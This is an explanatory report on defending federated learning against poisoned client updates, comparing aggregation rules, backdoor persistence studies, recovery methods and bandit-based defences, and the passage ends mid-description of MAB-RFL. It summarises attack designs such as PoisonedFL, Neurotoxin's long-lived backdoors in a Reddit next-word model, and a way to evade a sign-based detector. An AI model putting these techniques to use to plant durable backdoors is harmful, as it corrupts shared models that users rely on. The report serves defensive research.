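# Defending federated learning against poisoning over time: bandit, sequential and game-theoretic models

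## Federated training, poisoned updates and the server's choices

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send only the resulting changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them into a new version. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, Apple trains speech recognition for Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank trains a model of credit risk. Because the server has no access to the data, it cannot fully check the changes it receives. An attacker who controls some clients can exploit this by sending changes designed to corrupt the shared model, an attack known as poisoning.

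Training runs for hundreds of rounds, and in each round the server must decide whose updates to include and how to combine them. Researchers have modelled this decision as a bandit problem, in which the server judges each round by its immediate result; as a Markov decision process, in which each choice also affects the model in later rounds; and as a game, in which the attacker responds to the defence. All three approaches assume the same training loop.

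### One round of training

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, break a round into three steps. The server sends the current global model to the clients, or to a subset of them. Each of these clients starts from that model, trains it a little further on its own data, and returns an update. The server then combines the updates with an aggregation rule and moves the global model:

new model = old model − learning rate × Agg(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

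Here g₁ to gₙ are the clients' updates, each a list with one number per model parameter, and Agg is the aggregation rule. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the minus sign, which suits updates that point in the direction of rising error, because the server then steps the other way. Cao and colleagues define an update as the client's new model minus the old one, so they use a plus sign. Both conventions describe the same procedure.

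The usual aggregation rule is federated averaging (FedAvg), a mean that weights each client by its number of training examples. A client can lie about that number, so servers that expect attackers give every client the same weight, as Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) note in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*.

In cross-device training, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server samples a small fraction of them for each round. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations, at most about a hundred, and all of them take part in every round.

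### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data but not its software. The simplest case is label flipping, where the attacker relabels the examples in each class, for instance changing every 3 to a 6. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training software itself and can send any numbers to the server. This is more powerful because the attacker can compute and send any update that poisoned data would produce, as well as updates that no data could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient is always 0 or 1, while a model poisoner can report 50. Model poisoning requires breaking into the device, however.

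Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, so a server that monitors only accuracy on ordinary inputs will miss it. Untargeted attacks can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy unattacked but reaches 78 to 82% under attack. An operator with no benchmark may well assume the lower figure is the best achievable.

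Many backdoor attacks combine both methods. The attacker trains on data with the trigger added, then multiplies the resulting update by a large factor so that averaging it with honest updates doesn't cancel its effect. Defenders often assume nothing about motive or method and refer to Byzantine clients, which may send anything, whether out of malice or because of a fault.

### What the standard rules do with an extreme update

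Suppose a model has two parameters, both equal to 5, and the learning rate is 0.1. Four honest clients send (0.9, 2.1), (1.2, 1.8), (0.7, 2.2) and (1.2, 1.9), which average to (1.0, 2.0). A fifth client sends (−30, 40).

The mean of all five updates is (−5.2, 9.6). One client reversed the direction of the first parameter and made the step in the second almost five times as large, and it could have moved the mean anywhere by sending larger numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately and returns (0.9, 2.1), close to the average of the honest updates.

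Norm clipping limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server shrinks any update longer than a threshold to that threshold, keeping its direction, and then averages the updates. The honest updates here have lengths between 2.1 and 2.4, so a threshold of 2.5 does not change them. The extreme update has length 50 and shrinks to (−1.5, 2.0). The mean is then (0.5, 2.0), so the attacker has still halved the step in the first parameter. A tighter threshold would not help much here, since below about 2.1 it would also shorten every honest update.

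The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest. It needs k to be at least the number of malicious clients, so it can tolerate only a minority of them.

Krum returns a single client's update. If at most f of n clients are malicious, the server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, Krum returns the fourth client's update.

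FLTrust relies on root data, a small clean dataset that the server collects itself. The server computes its own update from this data. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then rescales all client updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. If the server's update is (1, 2), the honest clients score about 0.99, while the extreme client still scores 0.45 because its update points partly in the same direction as the server's.

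| Rule | Aggregated update | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four honest clients | (1.0, 2.0) | (4.90, 4.80) |
| Mean of all five | (−5.2, 9.6) | (5.52, 4.04) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.9, 2.1) | (4.91, 4.79) |
| Norm clipping at 2.5 | (0.5, 2.0) | (4.95, 4.80) |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | (0.93, 2.07) | (4.91, 4.79) |
| Krum, f = 1 | (1.2, 1.9) | (4.88, 4.81) |
| FLTrust, server update (1, 2) | (0.76, 1.96) | (4.92, 4.80) |

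Tests with crude outliers make robust aggregation rules look better than they are. A competent attacker sends an update just inside the range of honest updates, and each rule then lets it shift the model slightly. Whether these small shifts add up depends on how long each one lasts in the model.

### Why honest clients look like outliers

Median, Krum and the trimmed mean all treat updates that differ from the majority as suspicious, which is reasonable when clients hold similar data. But a hospital for rare diseases has different patients from a general hospital, so its update will look suspicious even when it is honest. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested nine existing defences on data that varied freely between clients, some of which lacked whole classes, and found that none remained effective.

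*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple example. An odd number of honest clients each hold either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The true mean is about 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1. No single client is representative, so any rule that selects the most typical one gives the wrong answer.

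They then trained a digit classifier with 20 clients and no attackers, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the data was spread evenly over the clients, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 98.0% and the median 97.7%. When it was spread unevenly, averaging stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%, because the server was in effect discarding the clients that held the rare digits.

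An attacker can make this worse without sending anything abnormal. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a mimic attack, in which every malicious client copies the same honest client, so the rule over-represents that client. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 and unequal data, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, while plain averaging still reached 93%. They propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which resemble one another more than the raw updates do. But one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average, so groups of two can double the malicious share that the rule has to withstand.

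### No single rule wins

Most defence papers test a new rule against a handful of attacks. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, using two training algorithms and both equal and unequal data, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table gives some of the averages. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset of small colour photographs. FLAME, a defence against backdoors, clusters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. The data poisoning attacks were mostly backdoors. "Attack success" is the share of poisoned test inputs on which the model gave the attacker's answer.

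| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Attack success under data poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
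| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

The rankings change with the attack. Norm clipping is among the better rules against model poisoning on MNIST but nearly useless against backdoors. Krum does worse than no defence in the first column and is close to the best in the last. FLTrust performs best against model poisoning on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it still lets through nearly half of the data poisoning. Zhang and colleagues rate FLTrust and DnC, which filters outliers with a spectral method, as the strongest defences against model poisoning, and FLAME as the strongest against data poisoning.

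Nearly every aggregation rule did worse on unequal data. Against model poisoning, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of around 80% on such data, and the next best rules reached about 66%. FLTrust's root data came from the same distribution as the clients' data in these tests, an advantage that not every operator will have. Bucketing reached only 38.5% on MNIST under model poisoning. One likely reason is the share of attackers. In half of the benchmark's runs, 4 of 20 clients were malicious, so putting clients in groups of two could leave an attacker in 40% of the groups. The guarantee that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for bucketed Krum holds only below 25%.

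### How many clients an attacker could control

Papers in this literature commonly assume that 10 or 20% of clients are malicious, and many assume more. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) describes up to 30% as a realistic threat, and the experiments in *XFED* (2026) range from 1 to 30%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that such numbers make no sense for large deployments. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They estimate a practical maximum of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, compared with the 20 to 50% in earlier work on untargeted attacks.

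Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones. At the price they quote, about $25 per device, buying that many would cost $2.5 million, not counting what the attacker would pay people to break into the phones and keep the malicious code working. They point out that someone with that kind of access could make more money from bank fraud.

Sampling clients protects the model further. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, a malicious client appears in about one round in 200. If 20% are malicious, the average round includes ten of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that when the share of malicious clients stayed within the limits they considered practical, no attack reduced accuracy under a robust rule by more than about one percentage point. Norm clipping, which takes little computation, did as well as the more elaborate rules.

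I would not lean on their more striking claim, that plain averaging is also highly robust, without looking at how they measured it.

They scored each attack by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that trained well for 300 rounds and then collapsed would count as almost unharmed. They acknowledge that under plain averaging, a single model poisoner can ruin the global model if selected. Their study leaves out backdoors and assumes that the operator keeps fake accounts out.

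The share of malicious clients matters a good deal and varies between deployments. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) separates attackers who must take over real devices, and so hold under 1% of clients, from attackers who can register fake clients, and so may hold over 10%. Gboard and Siri face the first kind, while a service built on third-party code with weak sign-up checks may face the second. In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious hospital makes the share 10%, although Shejwalkar and colleagues think contracts and professional IT make model poisoning there unlikely.

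In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that 1 to 10% of clients are malicious and that clients are sampled at random. They calculate that in a federation of 100 clients with 10 sampled per round, an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability must control 71 of the 100. Under their more realistic conditions, backdoors still worked on several image and text tasks, but far less consistently. On one dataset of shopping records, a backdoor that reached a high success rate also severely reduced ordinary accuracy, which would have exposed the attack. They list a poisoning defence for only three of 14 federated learning platforms and simulators.

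Experiments with 10 to 20% malicious clients are stress tests for a phone keyboard, but they are closer to the conditions that an open service or a small consortium can expect.

### What the server can change, and what it cannot see

Since no fixed rule suits every attack, an operator has reason to adjust the defence during training. The server can change which clients it samples and which it excludes. It can also switch aggregation rules, and some researchers have it learn from reward which rule to use. Within a rule, it can raise or lower the clipping threshold, the number of values it trims or the learning rate. It can also cap how much data each client may contribute, which Shejwalkar and colleagues found very effective against data poisoning.

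Other measures act on the model after aggregation. The server can periodically audit the global model on root data and roll back to a saved copy if something looks wrong. Li and colleagues have the server choose both an aggregation rule and a post-training defence in each round, such as pruning parts of the network. The server applies the post-training defence to the copy it hands out and continues training from the original, so an overly harsh defence does not harm later rounds.

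These options differ in how much computation they need. Norm clipping needs about as much as averaging, while the work for Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in the round, which can be up to 5,000 in production. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the robust statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long as the plain mean, and DnC took 735 times as long.

The server has very little information for defending against poisoned updates. It has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an unusual update comes from unusual patients or from an attacker. The number of malicious clients is also unknown, although Krum and the trimmed mean both need it as an input. The attack's goal, its method and the trigger of any backdoor are unknown too. Some platforms also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server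 cannot compare individual updates.

The server cannot directly observe how well its last choice worked, because the true measure is the model's error on the clients' data, which the server does not have. In Li and colleagues' method, the server estimates that error from root data, synthetic examples generated from the root data, and simulated triggers. A backdoor whose trigger resembles none of the simulated ones may leave the estimate unchanged.

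## How long a poisoned update affects the model

Each round of training starts from the model that the previous round produced, so a poisoned update can keep doing damage after the client that sent it has left. The lasting effect of an update is the part of its influence on the global model that remains in later rounds. If this effect is close to zero, the server can judge each choice by its results in the same round, and a bandit model fits. If it is large, a choice that looks harmless now may reduce accuracy for the next hundred rounds, and the server needs a decision model that accounts for those rounds too.

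### A model with one parameter

Suppose the global model has a single parameter, and let the error be its distance from the right value. In each round honest clients pull the parameter back and an attacker pushes it away:

error next round = 0.9 × present error + 0.1 × push

A single push of size 1 produces an error of 0.1. Honest training then removes a tenth of the remaining error each round, so the error halves about every seven rounds. After 22 rounds, about a tenth of the original error remains, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.098.

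If the attacker repeats the same push in every round, the error rises towards 1, ten times the error from a single push. At that level, honest training removes as much error each round as the attacker adds. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each push at random, keeping the size the same, the pushes largely cancel. The variance v of the error settles where v = 0.81v + 0.01, so v ≈ 0.053 and the typical error is √v ≈ 0.23.

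Pushing in a constant direction gives an attacker a larger advantage when more of the error remains after each round. If a fraction a remains, pushing in a constant direction produces √((1 + a)/(1 − a)) times the typical error of pushing in random directions. This ratio is 1.7 for a = 0.5, 4.4 for a = 0.9 and 14 for a = 0.99.

A myopic server greatly underestimates the damage from a poisoned update. A single push of size 1 causes errors in successive rounds of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1. The server counts only the first error, a tenth of the total. It would need a horizon of about 22 rounds to count 90% of the damage.

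A server that scores each rule by the error right after using it can also credit the wrong rule. Suppose the server uses plain averaging for 20 rounds under a constant attack, and the error reaches 0.88. The server then switches to a rule that blocks the attacker completely, but the error in the next round is still 0.79. One round of plain averaging on a clean model would have given an error of 0.1, so a server comparing these two errors would choose averaging. Scoring the change in error instead of its level solves the problem in this example, but in real training the change over one round can easily be smaller than the measurement noise.

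Neural networks differ from this example in several ways. Honest clients correct some parameters constantly and others hardly at all, so no single number describes how fast damage fades. Many settings of the weights work about equally well, so the model has no single right value to return to. An early push may also move it to a worse setting, where it stays despite further honest training. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to how far the weights have shifted, since a network may tolerate a small shift and fail after a larger one. A real attacker also receives the current global model whenever the server selects one of its clients, so it can adjust its pushes.

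### Attacks that cancel themselves

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier untargeted attacks lose much of their effect, as the random pushes do, because the updates of one round often undo those of the round before. These attacks craft their updates separately in each round.

To measure this, they counted the share of parameters that a malicious client pushes in the opposite direction from the previous round. Random signs would give 50%. The test used MNIST digits, trimmed-mean aggregation, and one fake client for every five genuine ones. For MPAF, an attack that needs no knowledge of honest clients, the share never fell below 35%. The Fang attack, which looks for the most damaging update in each round, reversed only about 10% of parameters during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error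 was high. The share then rose above 40%, and the model became accurate again while the attack was still running. The attack, the aggregation rule and the number of attackers stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the malicious updates cancelled each other out, although the stage of training also changed.

In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker picks one random direction at the start and keeps pushing the model that way, adjusting the size of the updates according to whether the model has been moving in that direction. A random direction is enough because a large enough move in one ruins an accurate model. The attacker doesn't need any honest client's data or need to know which defence the server uses.

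Xie and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets with 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients. The server sampled a tenth of the clients each round. Three of the eight defences have not appeared earlier in this report. Multi-Krum averages several updates chosen by Krum's score. FLCert trains several global models on separate groups of clients and takes a majority vote. FLDetector flags clients whose updates do not fit their own history. The table gives the final model's error rate, which is the share of test inputs it got wrong. It also shows the highest error rate from seven earlier attacks, five of which had access to every genuine client's update. Guessing would give an error rate of 90% on MNIST and 99% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes.

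| Defence | MNIST, no attack | Strongest earlier attack | PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Strongest earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 73.6% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% | 16.7% | 50.2% | 70.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 8.4% | 70.0% | 53.9% |
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% | 8.3% | 26.0% | 70.7% |
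| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% | 21.5% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 4.3% | 88.6% | 12.3% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| FLCert | 3.3% | 6.5% | 88.1% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 43.6% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% | 99.7% | 90.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the error was about 90% under six of the defences, 89% under FLTrust and 80% under FLAME. PoisonedFL did more damage than every earlier attack in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and defence. In six others, PoisonedFL and at least one earlier attack both reduced the model to guessing or close to it.

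The defences fail because they weaken each push without changing its direction. In the one-parameter example, a defence that removes four fifths of every push holds the typical error from random pushes to 0.05, but the error from constant pushes still settles at 0.2. The distances in the Purchase experiments fit this account. Under the median, PoisonedFL moved the global model 709 units from its starting point, while no earlier attack moved it more than 114. Under FLAME, which had the lowest error on that dataset, PoisonedFL moved it only 66. Distance does not fully determine harm, though, since under the trimmed mean the Fang attack did more harm than PoisonedFL while moving the model less than a tenth as far.

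Xie and colleagues built a detector for attacks that keep pushing the model in a constant direction. It looks for clients whose updates rarely change sign, and it worked well until the researchers let the attack vary a small share of its signs at random. The detector then caught no fake clients, and the attack still ruined the model. The researchers also tried rescaling the model's total movement to a fixed length, which lowered the error but left it high because the model had still moved in the wrong direction.

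These results apply to services where an attacker can register many fake clients. When there were 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, PoisonedFL still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The attack weakened as the share fell towards 1%, the lowest Xie and colleagues tested. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that the share in a model poisoning attack on a large phone deployment would be a hundredth of that 1%. Xie and colleagues also accept that their attack would be harder to mount among hospitals or banks that vet their members.

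### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

PoisonedFL keeps attacking until training ends, so it shows how damage accumulates but not how long it would last afterwards. Work on backdoors measures this directly. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that a single malicious update immediately raised a backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, after which the rate gradually declined. Even a fairly weak backdoor in a next-word prediction model still worked more than 20 rounds later. Backdoors triggered by common phrases faded sooner, probably because honest clients' text contained the same phrases and training on it overwrote the backdoor.

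Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, based an attack on this explanation. Honest updates change a small number of parameters a lot and the rest very little. A backdoor in the heavily changed parameters soon disappears, so Neurotoxin alters only those that honest clients rarely change. In terms of the one-parameter example, their surviving fraction is close to 1.

They defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves in which the model still gives the attacker's answer on more than half of the poisoned test inputs. Most of their tests used norm clipping and a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 devices, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled one device in each of 40 to 150 rounds.

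| Test on the Reddit model | Lifespan of an ordinary backdoor | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demonstration | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 devices per round | 56 | 154 |

In the last test, only one update in 2,000 came from the attacker. Adding a little random noise to the model cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, but cut the ordinary backdoor's only from 17 to 13. The noise reaches every parameter, including those that honest clients don't change.

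An attacker can also anticipate honest clients' later updates when constructing its own, as in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022). On two language tasks, this attack's backdoor reached full success while the standard attack's was still below 50%, but the advantage was slight after the last malicious round.

Later attacks raised survival from dozens of rounds to hundreds:

- In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The backdoor remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds, while one planted with Neurotoxin gradually declined.
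- In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. Without a defence, the backdoor kept a success rate above 90% for over 900 rounds, practically until the experiment stopped at round 3,000, so its full lifespan could be longer.
- In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), 700 honest rounds followed 300 rounds of attack. After 600 of them the backdoor was still above 50% in half the scenarios.

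*DOPA* (2025) reports even larger figures. With a single malicious client, attack success stays near 100% through 2,000 rounds under some defences and up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. These counts describe persistence over a training run, so they are not comparable with lifespans measured from when the attacker leaves.

The threshold matters just as much. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), the backdoor's accuracy was at least 50% in only 1 to 10 of the rounds after the attack, depending on the configuration, but at least 25% in 272 to 387 of them. Under the usual 50% threshold, the backdoor would seem gone within ten rounds, even though it still worked on at least a quarter of triggered inputs hundreds of rounds later.

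Some researchers try to explain a backdoor's durability through frequency. One can write a model's weights as a sum of slow and fast waves, of which the slow ones are the low-frequency components. An experiment in *FreqFed* (2023) replaced these components with clean ones and tried to train the backdoor into the rest. The backdoor's success rate was 0%, even without a defence. *ProtegoFed* (2026) draws on earlier findings that networks learn low-frequency patterns faster and that backdoors tend towards them. Frequency can also describe the trigger, and *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) points to evidence that training preserves some frequency bands of a trigger better than others.

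These findings show how easily a backdoor forms and which components carry it, but they do not measure how many rounds it survives. The idea that low-frequency backdoors last longer is therefore still a guess. Honest training also uses low-frequency components, so it could just as well erase these backdoors sooner.

### Critical learning periods

Damage might also last because of when it happens. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) trained image classifiers with 64 clients, 12 of them in each round. Each client started with only part of its data (30% in one series) and switched to the full set at a later round. When the switch came after about round 20, final accuracy stayed lower however long training continued. The effect persisted when they changed the learning-rate schedule, batch size and weight decay. They connect the effect to Fisher information,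 which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the model's outputs. Fisher information rises sharply in the early rounds and later falls.

In that experiment, every client was missing data at the same time, which is a different kind of harm from poisoning by a minority of clients.

In *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) had untargeted poisoning attacks use more malicious clients during the critical period and fewer afterwards. This timing increased the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 6.85, even though the attacks used fewer malicious clients per round on average. The gain varied a lot between tasks. Under Multi-Krum, their own attack reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 13.8 percentage points without the timing and 28.6 with it, while for a model trained on Shakespeare's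 text the figures were 10.6 and 12.9. The attack continued at reduced strength after the critical period, so these results don't show how long the effect of a poisoned update lasts.

*DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier defence by the same group, uses this idea. The server treats a round as critical when a measure based on gradient size rises by at least 5%, and excludes every suspected client from that round. Later it only gives suspects less weight, since wrongly excluding honest clients also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with one network, four attacks lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 9.8 points under DeFL, compared with 9.4 to 26.9 under FLTrust and 34.3 to 45.0 under the trimmed mean. DeFL also has a new way of detecting malicious clients, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from timing.

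Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), label flipping confined to the first 75 rounds left the final results essentially unchanged, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to recover. In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024), clean training likewise corrected the effect of poisoning in the first 120 rounds, and poisoning late in training did more harm. *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (2025) found a stronger effect early in training, but it measured the attack's immediate effectiveness, in a test with two attackers and four honest clients.

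Late attacks also do more damage in the one-parameter example, even though it has no critical period. A constant push for 120 rounds followed by 80 clean rounds leaves an error of about 0.0002, while a constant push during the last 60 rounds leaves an error of almost 1 because no clean rounds follow to correct it.

The two sets of results are probably compatible, because the honest majority in the label-flipping experiments supplied correct examples from the first round, whereas Yan, Wang and Li withheld data from every client. A strong untargeted attack that gets past the aggregation rule may be closer to the latter. The server's operator therefore has reason to filter strictly shortly before releasing the model and, if they suspect a strong attack, in the first few dozen rounds as well.

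### What repair costs

The simplest repair is to keep the attackers out and continue training on honest updates. This works quickly against label flipping. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* found that accuracy on the attacked class returned to normal soon after the number of malicious clients taking part fell. Until the model recovers, however, users have a corrupted version. Ordinary backdoors survived 11 to 78 rounds of honest training in tests by Zhang, Panda and colleagues, and more durable ones can remain when training ends. The repair also depends on the server correctly judging that the attackers have gone.

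Rolling back to a copy saved before the attack loses all honest training since then. In the one-parameter example, waiting removes 90% of the error in 22 rounds, so going back 50 rounds would lose more time than waiting. If 99% of the error survived each round, waiting would take about 230 rounds, and rollback would lose less time unless the attack had begun even longer ago than that. To roll back, the server must also know when the attack began, which is difficult with a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

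Crab, the method in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), helps the server choose which saved copy of the model to return to. Once the server has identified the malicious clients, it estimates how strongly they influenced each copy and returns to the most recent one where their estimated influence is below a set threshold. It then rebuilds the model from that copy using a selection of the stored information, which saves memory and time.

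*FedRecover* (2022) reuses the honest clients' past work. During training, the server stores every global model and every client's update. After it detects the malicious clients, it repeats the training without them. Asking all the honest clients to compute their updates again would take as much work as training from scratch, so the server estimates most of those updates from the stored history. It requests exact updates only during a warm-up phase, at regular intervals, when an estimate looks abnormal, and in a final tuning phase.

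This takes much of the load off clients but requires a lot of storage. A model with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. With 100 clients per round and 1,000 rounds, the stored updates come to 4 terabytes. The method also cannot work under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. If detection misses a malicious client, recovery includes that client's poisoned updates again.

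### When rounds are nearly independent

A server can treat rounds as nearly independent if the effect of one choice has mostly faded before the server scores the next. Whether it has faded depends partly on how often attackers appear. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' phone deployment, about 200 rounds pass between one malicious client and the next, and ordinary damage fades well within that time, but there is no such gap if 20% of clients are malicious.

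The server can create a gap itself by keeping each rule for a block of rounds and scoring only the end of the block. In the one-parameter example, 1% of the earlier error remains after 44 rounds. Using 44-round blocks therefore makes the scores nearly independent, but a run of 500 rounds has room for only 11 blocks.

Blocks do not help against an early deficit that never fades or a backdoor that survives for hundreds of rounds. An attacker who keeps pushing in one direction is also a problem, because small pushes that each look harmless add up under any rule that lets some of them through. A backdoor that the score does not reflect can also build up while the rounds look independent.

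In Li and colleagues' method, the server's choice of post-training defence has no lasting effect, because it changes only the copy of the model that users receive.

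## Bandit models: learning from each round's result

When rounds are nearly independent, the server can learn a defence by trial and error. It tries an option, scores the round, and chooses high-scoring options more often. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits.

### The problem and its premise

A learner chooses one of K arms in each of T rounds. Each arm has an unknown mean reward. The chosen arm gives a noisy reward around its mean, and the learner doesn't see what the other arms would have given. The learner tries to maximize its total reward, which amounts to minimizing regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm every round. When the learner is a server, the arms can be clients, aggregation rules or candidates for an audit.

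Bandit models rest on the key assumption that a choice has no effect on later rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a bandit as a sequential decision problem with only one state, so no action can lead to a different state. The assumption also holds in a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a description of the round, called the context, before choosing. According to documentation from the software company MathWorks, earlier actions influence neither the rewards nor the observations, so the learner only has to find the action with the highest immediate reward.

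Rewards may still change over time for other reasons. *Agent57* (2020), a paper on game-playing programs, distinguishes stationary bandits, where each arm's reward distribution stays fixed, from non-stationary ones, where it can change between rounds. Federated learning is non-stationary at best, because the global model keeps improving and an update that helped in round 10 may add little in round 200. *VARS-FL* (2026), a method for choosing clients, therefore estimates each client's quality from a sliding window of recent rounds. This works if the server's own choices don't cause the change. If the server's choice in round 50 caused low scores in round 60, a window makes the estimates reflect those scores sooner, but the scores still count against the option in use in round 60.

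### Exploring and exploiting

A server that always picks the option with the best average so far may never return to a good aggregation rule after one unlucky round puts that rule behind a mediocre one. So it has to try options that look worse in some rounds (exploration) and use the option that looks best in the rest (exploitation).

Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. In the version that *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) gives of UCB1, the standard algorithm, the learner plays the arm with the highest score:

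score = average reward + c × √(ln(T/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of times the learner has played the arm, T is the number of rounds, δ is a small probability of error, and c is a constant. Suppose T = 500, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.2. The median has averaged 0.70 over 40 rounds and the trimmed mean 0.60 over 5 rounds. Their scores are 0.80 and 0.87, so the server tries the trimmed mean. If the trimmed mean keeps averaging 0.60, its score drops below the median's after five more rounds, and the server goes back to the median.

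Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of a bonus to explore. In the simplest case, each reward is 1 (success) or 0 (failure). *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) describes the learner's belief about an arm's success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. After s successes and f failures, the belief is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). This distribution has mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) and gets narrower as observations accumulate. In each round, the learner draws a random value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.

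Suppose the server has used one arm so often that it knows the success rate is close to 0.6, and has tried another only three times, with one success. Its belief about the second arm is Beta(2, 3), with a mean of 0.4. A draw from this distribution exceeds 0.6 about 18% of the time, so the server tries the second arm in about 18% of rounds. A server that always chose the arm with the higher average would never try it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives a three-armed example with the same split, in which the arms are chosen with probabilities of 0.82, 0.18 and practically zero.

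### Clients as arms: MAB-RFL

Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, use a bandit to decide which clients take part. Their method, MAB-RFL, keeps two counts for every client k. B counts the updates that the server judged benign and M those it judged malicious, and both start at 1. A round then has four steps:

1. For each client, the server draws a number p from Beta(B, M).
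2. It selects the client with probability p. If this leaves no clients at all, it picks a random group.
3. Two detectors examine the updates from the selected clients.
4. The server discards the updates that a detector rejects and adds 1 to M for those clients. It aggregates the other updates and adds 1 to B for the clients that sent them.

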